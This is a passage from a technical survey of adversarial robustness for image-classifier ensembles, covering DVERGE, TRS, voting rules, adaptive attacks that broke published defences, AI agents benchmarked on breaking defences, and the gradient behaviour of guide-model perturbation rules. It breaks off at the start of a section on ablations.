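Kariyappa and Qureshi tested five-member ensembles only against transfer attacks, which they generated on a separately trained ensemble with the same architecture. With ResNet-20 members and a perturbation budget of 0.03, accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks rose from 8.6% to 50.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. An ensemble of mixed architectures lost less clean accuracy, falling from 89.7% to 88.2%, and its lowest accuracy under attack rose from 10.6% to 42.4%.

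An attacker with the weights does far better than one without them. In tests by Yang and colleagues, white-box PGD with a budget of 0.03 reduced the accuracy of a five-member GAL ensemble to 0.5%.

### DVERGE: training on the other members' weaknesses

DVERGE searches for the non-robust features that each member uses and trains the other members to ignore them. It starts with two training images, say a dog x and a ship xₛ. For a member j, PGD looks for an image z that stays close to the ship but produces nearly the same activity as the dog in one of the member's layers:

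minimise ‖ fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x) ‖² subject to ‖ z − xₛ ‖∞ ≤ ε

where fⱼ is the output of the chosen layer. The result still looks like a ship to a person, but member j tends to classify it as a dog. It therefore contains features that member j associates with dogs and that people can't see. Every other member then trains to label this image a ship. The loss for member i is

Σ over j ≠ i of CE( member i's output on zⱼ, "ship" )

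All members first train on clean data and then take turns training further, with a layer picked at random in each epoch. This resembles adversarial training, except that no member trains on perturbations computed against itself. Each member can keep its non-robust features as long as the others use different ones.

In three-member ensembles, at a perturbation budget of 0.03, only 3–6% of the perturbations that fooled one DVERGE member also fooled another, compared with 60–70% for ADP and above 80% between two of the three GAL members. The separation is harder to maintain in larger ensembles. When Yang and colleagues trained five members with the distillation budget that had worked for three, 79% of the perturbations computed on one member of one pair fooled the other, so they chose a smaller distillation budget.

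They then compared whole ensembles of ResNet-20s, averaging the members' probabilities. In the transfer attack, an image counted as correct only if the ensemble correctly classified all 30 perturbed versions. The white-box attack was 50-step PGD.

| Training method | Members | Clean accuracy | Transfer attack, ε = 0.03 | White-box PGD, ε = 0.01 | White-box PGD, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
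| Ordinary | 3 | 93.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| ADP | 3 | 92.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 0% |
| GAL | 3 | 88.3% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 91.3% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 91.1% | 65.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 8 | 79.4% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 8 | 85.0% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

The DVERGE results are probably the best evidence for the ensemble argument. An ensemble of eight DVERGE members keeps nearly all the clean accuracy of an ordinary ensemble and correctly classifies 65% of images under a transfer attack that completely defeats an ordinary ensemble. Adversarial training does better under attack but lowers clean accuracy by about 15 points. The drop is unusually large here because ResNet-20 is too small to learn robust features well. Combining DVERGE with adversarial training recovers some of that accuracy and gives the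 best result against transfer attacks.

The 65% accuracy depends on the attacker computing perturbations on ordinary networks. It falls to 32.0% if the attacker uses a separately trained set of DVERGE ensembles, and to 10.7% if the attacker has the defended ensemble's weights. Yang and colleagues expected low white-box accuracy because DVERGE spreads vulnerabilities among the members without removing them, and they recommend adding adversarial training where white-box attacks matter.

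In the three-member ensemble, perturbations transfer between members only 3–6% of the time, but accuracy under white-box attack is still just 2.2%. Low transfer means only that a perturbation computed on one member alone seldom fools another, while the white-box attack searches for a single perturbation that fools several members at once.

### TRS: a bound on transfer, and the need for smoothness

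Transferability reduced smooth training, from *TRS* (2021), starts from a theoretical result about when two models F and G can share adversarial examples. It covers targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks a wrong label and tries to make both models output it. The probability that a perturbation succeeds on both is at most

(ξ_F + ξ_G) / ( ℓ − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

The numerator is the sum of the models' average losses on clean images. In the denominator, ℓ is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's label on any clean image, so it measures how much the attacker has to reduce the loss. The two terms subtracted from ℓ limit how much a perturbation of size ε can reduce it. B is the largest possible gradient, and S is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients at any input. β is the most that a gradient can change per unit of distance,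 so a smooth model has a small β.

The square root in the formula is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. One perturbation can follow both gradients fully if they point the same way, but not if they diverge.

Suppose, for illustration, that the clean losses add up to 0.1, ℓ is 3, εB is 1 and βε² is 0.5. If the gradients point in the same direction (S = 1), the denominator is 0.5 and at most 20% of attacks transfer. If the gradients are perpendicular (S = 0), the denominator rises to 0.79 and the limit falls to 13%. But if the models are less smooth and βε² is 1.2, the limit for perpendicular gradients is 108%, so the bound no longer restricts how many attacks can transfer.

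Low gradient similarity alone doesn't prevent transfer. A gradient describes the loss at one point, and in a model that isn't smooth it may be quite different a short distance away. Two models can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have decision boundaries so close together that one small step crosses both. *TRS* also proves a lower bound on transferability, which shows that accurate, smooth models with similar gradients must share many adversarial examples. Smoothness brings the lower and upper bounds closer together, which makes gradient similarity a better guide to transfer.

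The theorem requires smooth models with bounded gradients and a perturbation small enough to keep the denominator positive. It measures perturbations by Euclidean distance, and changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 gives a distance of about 1.7, which may well be too large for the bound to be informative. The bound also uses the highest similarity over all inputs, whereas training reduces similarity only at the training images. The theorem explains why the method might work but doesn't certify any particular ensemble.

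During training, TRS penalises two quantities for each pair of members. The first is the absolute value of the cosine between their gradients. This favours perpendicular gradients over opposite ones, which would make the members contradict each other. The second is the largest gradient size that PGD can find in a small region around each training image. Penalising it keeps gradients small throughout that region, which is a practical substitute for controlling β.

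An experiment without the smoothness penalty supports the theory well. At a budget of 0.02, the CIFAR-10 ensemble trained this way kept 56.1% accuracy under a single-step gradient attack. Its accuracy fell to 0.0% under 50-step PGD, even at half that budget. The members' gradients differed at the original images, which was enough to defend against an attack that uses only the gradients at those images.

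The full TRS method reached 50.5% accuracy under 50-step PGD at a budget of 0.01 and 15.1% at 0.02. DVERGE reached 37.1% and 10.5%, close to what Yang and colleagues had measured with three members. Penalising the gradient size only at the training images gave 15.7% and 0.5%, so most of the gain depends on smoothness in the region around them. TRS clearly improves on DVERGE, but 15.1% accuracy at two thirds of the usual budget is still little protection against an attacker who has the weights.

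Later work pursues the same aim by other methods. *LOTOS* (2024) applies orthogonality to the networks layer by layer instead of to their input gradients. According to the overview in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), some recent methods add adversarial training against various publicly available models. Others save time by training with faster but weaker attacks and enforcing diversity in the networks' internal representations.

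### Promoting one member and demoting another

*Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2021) divides the permitted perturbations of an image into a secure set and an insecure set for each ensemble member. The member classifies those in the secure set correctly and those in the insecure set incorrectly. With two members, every perturbation falls into one of four groups: both right, only the first right, only the second right, or both wrong. The training method tries to move perturbations out of the "both wrong" group and towards the "both right" group.

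When Bui and colleagues perturb an input to attack member 1, they always train member 1 to classify it correctly, as in adversarial training. If member 2 already classifies the perturbed input correctly, they also train member 2 on the correct label, which they call promoting. If member 2 gets it wrong, they train member 2 to make its prediction as uncertain as possible, which they call demoting.

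Demoting improves the ensemble's average prediction. Suppose the correct class is "dog", and member 1 gives it a probability of 0.6 and "cat" and "truck" 0.2 each. If member 2 gives "truck" 0.9, the average for "truck" is 0.55 and the ensemble is wrong. If member 2 instead gives each of the three classes a third, "dog" wins with an average of 0.47.

On CIFAR-10, with ResNet members and a budget of 8/255, the two-member ensemble reached 45.8% accuracy under 250-step PGD and the three-member ensemble reached 48.6%. An adversarially trained version of ADP reached 44.2% with two members and 45.1% with three, and ordinary adversarial training of the whole ensemble reached 42.8% and 43.8%. Under AutoAttack, run on 1,000 images, the three-member ensemble fell to 20.8% and ordinary adversarial training to 18.4%, so PGD greatly overstated the robustness of all these ensembles.

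Bui and colleagues' two-member ensemble beat ADP even though perturbations transferred more easily between its members than between ADP's. Its members were individually stronger, with about 41.5% accuracy under direct PGD attack compared with about 32% for ADP's. Both members were wrong on 49.5% of attacked images in each ensemble. The advantage came from the images that both members classified correctly, which made up 39.9% of the total for their ensemble and 25.7% for ADP.

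They concluded that an ensemble can't be secure against white-box attacks unless its members resist direct attacks. They call this a hypothesis, and it isn't logically necessary. Three weak members that vote would be secure if no permitted perturbation fooled two of them at once. But nobody in this field has come close to that at the usual perturbation budget, and DVERGE's white-box results fit the hypothesis well.

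### Averages, sums and votes

If the members have to be robust anyway, a simpler approach is to combine networks that are already adversarially trained. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, found that the rule for combining them then matters a good deal. There are three common rules:

- Averaged probabilities: apply softmax to each member's logits, then average the results.
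- Summed logits: add the logits and pick the class with the largest total.
- Majority vote: let each member pick a class, then choose the most common one.

Suppose two members have logits of 3 for "dog" and 1 for "truck", and an attack has pushed the third member's logits to −2 and 9. Summing the logits gives 4 for "dog" and 11 for "truck", so the one fooled member outweighs the two correct ones. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.59 for "dog", which is enough to win, because no member can contribute more than a third of the total. A majority vote also picks "dog", by two to one. Averaging can fail where voting succeeds. If the two correct members give "dog" a probability of only 0.55 each and the third gives it 0.01, the average is 0.37 and "truck" wins.

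Devvrit and colleagues saw this problem in an ensemble of three networks trained with PGD, TRADES and MART, a variant of TRADES that accounts for whether the network classifies each image correctly. The ensemble summed its members' logits, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.9%, lower than the MART network's 54.9% alone. On the perturbations the attack produced, the TRADES and MART members were right about two thirds of the time, but the PGD-trained member was right only 48.8% of the time and shifted the summed logits towards the wrong class.

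The same kinds of network reached 57.3% with a majority vote. Voting helped much less when the members were alike. Three TRADES networks reached 54.9% with a vote, compared with 54.1% for one TRADES network. Summing the three networks' logits instead gave 56.4%. Devvrit and colleagues infer that different training losses produce more varied decision boundaries.

The comparison between voting and summing isn't entirely fair, because a vote gives the attacker no gradient. Devvrit and colleagues had to design new attacks for it. At each step, the strongest one targets whichever correct member is least confident in the true class. Attacking the vote through summed logits left 65.2% accuracy, eight points more than the strongest new attack did, so the measured robustness of a voting ensemble depends heavily on how well the attack suits it. Ravikumar and colleagues found that one member's gradient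 can dominate an attack on the whole ensemble and make the attack weaker.

Devvrit and colleagues then tested every combination of three from seven kinds of adversarially trained network. The best combination reached 59.8% at a budget of about 8/255, about two points more than the 57.6% its strongest member reached alone. Classifying each image took all three networks.

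## The case for trusting only adaptive attacks

An ensemble's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used to test it. ADP, for example, lost most of its measured robustness when another group retrained it and ran a longer PGD attack. Evaluators have seen this happen so often that they give little weight to a defence's robust accuracy until someone has tested it with an attack designed for that defence. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

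Much of the evaluators' vocabulary comes from Athalye and colleagues. They examined nine papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2018. All nine reported resistance to white-box attacks, and none offered a proof. In seven, the apparent robustness came from obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues' term for gradient masking that follows from the way the defence works. They broke six of these defences completely and one partly.

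### Obfuscated gradients

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction for changing the pixel, even though a slightly larger change would alter the code and perhaps the label.

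Athalye and colleagues got around this problem with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker computes the prediction with the real defence, but computes the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. This gradient is approximate, so the attack needs more steps. The encoding's designers had measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget, and BPDA lowered it to 0%.

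Stochastic gradients arise when a defence randomises the image or the network at test time. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, which is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). One defence for ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs, randomly resized each image and padded it with zeros. EOT lowered its accuracy to 0%. Its designers had reported 32.8% under their strongest attack and had considered an attack over a large set of draws "computationally impossible".

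Gradients vanish or explode in long chains of computation because the gradient through a chain is a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.9, for example, multiply to about 0.00003. PixelDefend has such a chain. It uses a generative model to rebuild each image as a more probable one before classifying it. BPDA, which avoids differentiating through the chain, lowered PixelDefend's accuracy from 46% to 9%.

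A defence's own results often show signs of these problems. A multi-step attack should do at least as well as a single-step one, and an attacker with the weights should do at least as well as one without them. Larger budgets should lower accuracy, eventually to zero. Random sampling shouldn't find adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks fail. When a result breaks one of these rules, the most likely explanation is that the attack isn't working properly.

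An attack with access to a model's weights should be at least as strong as one without it, but thermometer encoding with adversarial training broke this rule. Its reported accuracy was 80% under white-box attack, while perturbations transferred from another model reduced it to 67%. BPDA then reduced it to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy claimed in the other two papers, which both presented forms of adversarial training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues.

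A guide-trained classifier has no encoding, random step or image rebuilding at test time, so its design avoids these causes of gradient masking. But masking can also develop during training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* describes how networks trained on single-step attacks can learn a loss surface with small distortions around each training image. The single-step attack then produces weak perturbations, so the network is never trained against strong ones. An attack can escape the distorted region by taking a small random step before following the gradient.

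### What makes an attack adaptive

Athalye and colleagues hold that an adaptive attacker should be limited only by the threat model, the stated conditions of the attack, such as full access to the weights and a perturbation budget of 0.031. The threat model shouldn't include an artificial limit on computing time. If finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on another, the first defence is no more robust.

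If the designers change their defence to stop an adaptive attack, that attack is no longer adaptive and somebody has to design a new one. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a test set. A designer who adjusts a defence until it withstands a fixed attack is doing something like training on the test data.

They also recommend running many attacks and reporting the best result for each image. Suppose there are ten test images, and one attack fools images 1 to 4 while another fools images 4 to 7. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, which is the figure a paper would give if it reported the stronger attack's average. But an attacker with the weights can try both on a private copy of the model and use whichever works, so only images 8, 9 and 10 are safe and the correct figure is 30%. AutoAttack applies this rule to its own four attacks.

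### Thirteen defences that had passed their own tests

Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of defence papers that included adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to cover a variety of ideas, and circumvented them all. For twelve of the defences, the designers replied and confirmed the results.

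Many of the original adaptive attacks copied attacks that had broken earlier defences, with little thought about how the new defence differed. Tramèr and colleagues warn readers against reusing their attacks in the same way, because for any given attack it is possible to build a defence that stops it without being robust. They want others to copy the process they used to develop the attacks.

They began by reading the paper and the code to find which parts of the defence affected the prediction. One classifier combined three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a step that rejected suspicious inputs. Three of the four terms hardly varied between classes. PGD on the remaining term lowered the classifier's accuracy below 5%. The rejection step, when switched on, caught only 10–20% of the resulting images.

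The next task was to choose a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success. One defence paired an ordinary classifier with ten adversarially trained detectors, one for each class, and rejected an image if the detector for the predicted class gave it a low score. Its designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. But if the classifier predicts "cat", only the cat detector's score determines whether the image is rejected. The attack could use its whole budget to raise the truck detector's score while the cat detector's score stayed too low for the image to be accepted.

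Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn, first pushing the classifier towards it and then raising the matching detector's score. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

Any change to the training loss is a reason to doubt a defence's reported robustness, because the standard cross-entropy attack may not suit the resulting network. One defence trained a network to place each image near a fixed centre for its class. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, and cross-entropy is hard to optimise with gaps that large. An attack that moved images towards the centre of a wrong class lowered accuracy from 24% to under 0.5%. LBGAT and its successors also change the training loss, so their reported robustness deserves the same doubt, although AutoAttack reduces the risk by including a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the logits.

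Tramèr and colleagues added complexity only when a simple attack failed, because simple attacks are much easier to diagnose. One detector rejected images whose predictions changed under random noise and images that lay too far from a decision boundary. Its designers had attacked it with a sum of four loss terms. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial example, which passes the noise test, and then searched along the straight line back to the original image for a point that passed both tests. This lowered accuracy to 0% with no detections.

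Tramèr and colleagues also found that some defences that include adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak for the modified network. The k-winners-take-all defence, for example, keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so tiny changes to the image make the loss jump. Its adversarially trained version had a reported accuracy of 50.0%. When they smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, accuracy fell to 0.16%. Any method that changes how the training perturbations are built, as D2R does, runs some risk of the same problem.

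### Breaking ADP

Three of the thirteen defences were ensembles, including ADP, which trains its members to favour different wrong classes. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in ADP's training loss that should mask gradients, so they expected ordinary attacks to work. They found two oddities in the published results. At a budget of 0.02, ADP appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained model (30.4% against 27.8%), which was unlikely to be true. PGD also did worse than a nearly identical attack that starts from the original image instead of a random point.

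Both oddities suggested that the attacks had stopped too early. They had used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel that started at its original value could just reach the edge of the budget. But with a budget of 0.01, if PGD's random start puts a pixel 0.006 below its original value, ten steps can raise it to at most 0.004 above that value. This probably explains why the random start made the attack worse.

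Tramèr and colleagues took the designers' own trained ensemble and evaluation code, and strengthened the attack a little at a time:

| Attack at a budget of 0.01 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original attack, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, repeated three times per image | 7% |
| Followed by a boundary attack | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated | 0% |

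Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference, so it had converged. The last few images needed a different search, the boundary attack by Brendel and Bethge, which starts from a heavily perturbed image that the ensemble already misclassifies. It then moves along the border between right and wrong predictions towards the original image, until the perturbation fits within the budget.

Most of the fall came from changing two settings of a standard attack. At a third of the usual budget, ADP's diversity had made adversarial examples slower to find but had not removed them.

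The other two ensembles did no better. One gave each member a different yes-or-no task and combined the answers like an error-correcting code. Its designers reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure can't be right, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same grey, which limits a classifier with ten equally common classes to about 10% accuracy. The error came from a series of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations and used a Carlini–Wagner loss with several restarts, which reduced accuracy to below 5%.

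The third ensemble took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers at different precisions. PGD on the average of their probabilities reduced accuracy to 1.5%, even though averaging probabilities isn't quite the same as taking a majority vote.

### Combining weak defences

Tramèr and colleagues had reason to expect this. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues had already tested whether several weak defences could make a strong one. They attacked three combinations and measured the average Euclidean distance between the original images and the successful adversarial examples. A stronger defence should require a greater distance. For the first two combinations, their attacks succeeded on every image in their samples.

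Feature squeezing runs a classifier on an image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. The two simplifications should complement each other, since one removes small changes to many pixels and the other removes large changes to a few. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, a successful attack required a distortion of 1.38 with no defence, 3.86 with colour reduction alone and 4.76 with the full system. On CIFAR-10, it required less distortion against the full system (0.60) than against colour reduction alone (0.95).

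The CIFAR-10 attack on colour reduction alone must have missed smaller perturbations. An adversarial image that passes the full system gets nearly the same prediction with and without colour reduction, so it almost always defeats colour reduction too. The figures are therefore not evidence that adding a defence made the classifier weaker. A better attack can always lower the distances an earlier attack found, just as it can lower robust accuracy.

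Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, got past the same system on both datasets by running existing attacks at stronger settings.

The second combination pairs one general classifier with many specialists, each of which knows only some of the classes, and treats disagreement as a sign of attack. He et al. added up the losses of all the relevant classifiers and found images to which they all gave the same wrong label. The average distance from the original images was 2.50, 81% more than for a single classifier. Part of the increase may be because the attack had to reach a randomly chosen wrong label instead of any wrong label.

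For the third, they joined three detectors whose designers had never meant them to work together, and rejected an image if any detector objected. To attack all three at once, they treated "adversarial" as an extra class with the logit

(D + 1) × (largest ordinary logit)

where D is the highest of the three detector scores and a positive score means rejection. If the largest ordinary logit is 5 and D is 0.2, the extra class scores 6 and the system rejects the image. When the attack pushes D down to −0.2, the extra class scores only 4 and the image gets through. The distance rose from 0.11 for the undefended network to 0.18, and the changes were still invisible.

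He et al. think these detectors add little to one another because attacks transfer between them. Two of the detectors are trained classifiers, and the third measures how typical an image's internal features are. Images that evaded either trained detector also evaded the third at least 92% of the time, but images that evaded the third evaded the trained detectors only about 20% of the time. Transfer probably helps the attacker, but DVERGE's white-box results show that a joint attack can succeed even when very few perturbations transfer between ensemble members.

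These experiments show that combining defences isn't enough by itself, but they don't rule out that some combinations work. Meng, Su and colleagues argue in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong* that combining many weak defences, in their case transformations of the input image, can be effective. An evaluator would still want to test each new ensemble with an attack on all its parts at once.

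### Objections to the evaluators' standard

Adaptive attacks are hard to standardise. If two defences face different custom attacks, a difference in robust accuracy may come from the attacks rather than the defences. AutoAttack gives every defence the same test, so comparisons between defences rely on it. Tramèr and colleagues accept fixed attacks as a sanity check but not as the main evidence. AutoAttack's designers had tested it on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and on two of them it succeeded only partly, while the custom attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't run directly on defences that reject inputs.

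The result also depends on the attacker's skill and patience. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers of the ten-detector defence had done everything right, and at first expected it to resist their own attack. Noticing that the loss was slightly wrong took experience. The amount of computation required can also stop a good attacker. Tramèr and colleagues left one version of a defence called ME-Net untested because training it would have taken about ten years of processor time. As a partial remedy, they publish the whole process, including failed attempts, and release the code so that others can continue.

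The most serious objection is that a defence can never pass, because somebody may still find a better attack after others fail. Tramèr and colleagues admit that their own evaluations are "ultimately always" empirical. A second version of the ten-detector defence kept 37% accuracy after their best attack, down from 55%. They gave reasons for thinking the true figure wasn't much lower: the defence was simple and showed no sign of masking, their attack was also simple, and doubling the steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point.

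That is a judgement, not a proof, but other people can check it. This kind of judgement is also why evaluators trust adversarial training more than most alternatives. Its mechanism is simple, and many skilled attackers have failed to lower its accuracy by much.

Even a successful attack refutes only the robustness claimed for a defence, and the underlying idea may still have some value. ME-Net trains a network on images with many pixels missing. Tramèr and colleagues lowered its accuracy from 35% to 15%, but they could not get the bare network below 10%, which is remarkable for a network without adversarial training.

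### Can AI agents design the attacks?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that no automated tool, however sophisticated, could evaluate defences comprehensively. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) recounts that the best way to break most image defences was for a person to write some code and then run it. Much of the work was already automatic, but a person had to decide what the code should do.

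Carlini and Tramèr later helped build AutoAdvExBench, which tests whether AI agents could take over that part. It contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness. For each defence, the agent gets the code and must produce perturbed versions of 1,000 images. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

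The first version, from March 2025, had a best result of 21% on the research defences. In the conference version that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) raised the figure to 30% with a newer model and 37% with several agents together:

| Attacker | Research defences broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
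| Strongest ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

The exercises use the same kinds of defence in clean, readable code, so much of the gap comes from research software being hard to work with. None of the agents in the March version broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. But some failures were in attack design. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences running in a suitable form and obtained gradients for 22. It built a working single-step attack on 13 and a successful full attack on 11. It never found a fix when the gradients existed but pointed the wrong way.

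These results refute the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated at all. They don't refute the narrower claim about comprehensive evaluation, because an agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust. But a human attacker's failure is weak evidence too, so the difference between them is skill, and that gap has probably narrowed. All four results come from models that were current in mid-2025, and AI agents have since become far better at long programming tasks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than thirty existing methods, and the paper argues that automated attack research should now be the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

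## Are perturbations built with a guide model stronger than projected gradient descent?

Two of the guide-model methods change both the loss and the attack used during training. In DYNAT, Liu and colleagues replace the true label in the attack with the guide's prediction. In D2R, Liu and colleagues use the guide's whole output instead, which they call collaborative adversarial generation (CAG). They say earlier methods have two main weaknesses, one of which is that they usually compute perturbations from a single network.

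"Stronger" can mean better at making a trained network fail, which is what an attacker wants, or better at making a network robust when it trains on the perturbations, which is what a defender wants. The experiments in both papers measure only the second, but we can infer a good deal about the first from the formulas.

### Four rules for the same search

All four rules below run about ten steps of the PGD search around the clean image x, and the target T then trains on the resulting image x′. They differ only in the quantity that the search increases:

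| Rule | Quantity that the search increases | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | CE( T(x′), y ) | the true label y |
| TRADES | KL( T(x′) ‖ T(x) ) | the target's own output on the clean image |
| DYNAT | CE( T(x′), ŷ ) | the guide's predicted class ŷ on the clean image |
| CAG | KL( T(x′) ‖ G(x) ) | the guide's full output on the clean image |

Each rule pushes the target's output on x′ away from a reference. TRADES needs a random start, which torchattacks, a library of attack code, creates by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a thirtieth of the usual budget. CAG could start from the clean image, because the guide and the target normally give different outputs on it.

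The CAG formula is older than D2R. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used it for RSLAD in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, with a small student as the target and a fixed robust teacher as the guide. In D2R, the guide is still learning and trains mainly on clean images.

### How the guide affects the gradient

The guide receives only x, which doesn't change during the search, so the trainer can compute G(x) once and treat it as constant. Only T(x′) depends on x′, so no gradient passes through the guide.

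Let zᵢ be the target's logit for class i. By the chain rule, the gradient that the search follows is

Σᵢ wᵢ · ∇zᵢ(x′)

Here ∇zᵢ(x′) is the direction in pixel space that raises logit i fastest. It depends on the target's weights and the current image, and is the same under all four rules. The reference affects only the coefficients wᵢ, which set how strongly the search raises or lowers each logit.

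Write p for the target's probabilities on x′ and q for the reference probabilities. For cross-entropy, wᵢ is pᵢ − 1 for the labelled class and pᵢ for every other class. For the KL divergence, raising logit i changes pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and every other pⱼ at the rate −pᵢpⱼ. Differentiating Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ) with these rates gives

wᵢ = pᵢ · ( log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − KL(p ‖ q) )

CAG is therefore a white-box step on the target with a different reference. It searches the same set of permitted images as PGD. For one small step, no rule can raise the cross-entropy on the true label more than PGD does, because PGD follows the steepest direction for that loss. Another rule could still be a stronger attack over many steps, since following the steepest direction at each step doesn't always lead to the highest loss. The Carlini–Wagner loss often beats cross-entropy in this way.

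The formula for DYNAT is simpler still. Whenever the guide classifies the clean image correctly, ŷ equals y and DYNAT's step is exactly PGD's.

### A worked example

The following numbers are calculated from the formula, not measured on a trained network. Suppose the classes are dog, cat and truck, and the image shows a dog. A negative weight lowers a logit and a positive weight raises it.

| Guide on the clean image | Guide's output G(x) | Target's current output T(x′) | PGD weights | CAG weights |
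|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and more confident than the target | (0.9, 0.07, 0.03) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (−0.555, 0.280, 0.275) |
| Right, but less confident than the target | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.176, −0.098, −0.078) |
| Wrong | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.287, −0.357, 0.070) |

In the first case, the KL divergence is 0.522 and the dog weight is 0.5 × (log(0.5/0.9) − 0.522) = −0.555, so CAG lowers the dog logit much as PGD does. The two rules move most pixels the same way and disagree only where the weighted changes in the logits nearly cancel. For example, if brightening a pixel raises the three logits at rates of 1.0, 0.4 and 1.8, the weighted sum is −0.02 under PGD and 0.05 under CAG, so PGD darkens the pixel and CAG brightens it.

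In the second case, CAG raises the target's confidence that the image is a dog. The target is already more confident than the guide, and the KL divergence grows when the target moves away from the guide in either direction. Each step widens the gap, so the next step pushes in the same direction. Cross-entropy can never raise the target's confidence in this way, because its weight on the true class is p − 1, which is always negative.

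The divergence from the guide reaches 0.69 if the target's output moves all the way to "dog", and 1.61 if it moves all the way to "truck". The larger value belongs to an adversarial example, but a search that follows the local slope may climb towards the smaller one and end at an image that the target classifies correctly with more confidence than before.

The second case is probably uncommon once the guide has trained for a while, because networks trained on clean images tend to be more confident than adversarially trained ones. However, D2R's loss reduces this difference in confidence by pulling the guide's outputs towards the target's.

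In the third case, the guide mistakes the clean dog for a cat. CAG raises the dog logit and lowers the cat logit, which pushes the target towards the true label, the opposite of what an attacker wants. DYNAT does the same, with weights of (0.5, −0.7, 0.2). Both rules are still consistent with the training that follows, because they move the target away from the guide's answer and the target is then trained to match that answer.

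Such mistakes are common early in training, so DYNAT's perturbations start weak and get stronger as the guide improves. Liu and colleagues consider this an advantage.

### A confident guide and the order of the KL divergence

A very confident guide can also change which wrong class CAG favours. If the target's output stays at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the guide's output is (0.99, 0.0099, 0.0001), the CAG weights are −1.44 for dog, 0.36 for cat and 1.08 for truck. The search pushes three times as hard towards "truck" as towards "cat", although the target currently gives "cat" the higher probability. PGD would push harder towards "cat".

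That emphasis suits a guide's original purpose, which was to stop the target from confusing dissimilar classes. But it looks like a poor way to fool the target quickly, because the boundary with "cat" is probably closer.

This behaviour depends on which distribution comes first in the divergence. D2R's formula puts the target's output first, as does Zi and colleagues' formula for TRADES. But the code for the TRADES attack in torchattacks computes the reverse, KL(reference ‖ target). The two orders are easy to swap by mistake, because the PyTorch function for the divergence takes its arguments in the opposite order to the usual notation.

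With the order reversed, the weights become pᵢ − qᵢ. In the three cases in the table they are (−0.40, 0.23, 0.17), (0.20, −0.10, −0.10) and (0.30, −0.40, 0.10), so every sign stays the same. But with the very confident guide they are about (−0.49, 0.29, 0.20), which is almost exactly PGD. CAG can therefore raise the true class with either order, but it pushes strongly towards "truck" only with the printed one. A reimplementation of CAG should use the same order as the code behind the published results.

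### What training on the perturbations achieves

Several ablations change the perturbation rule and leave the rest of the training method alone. All of these are on CIFAR-10:

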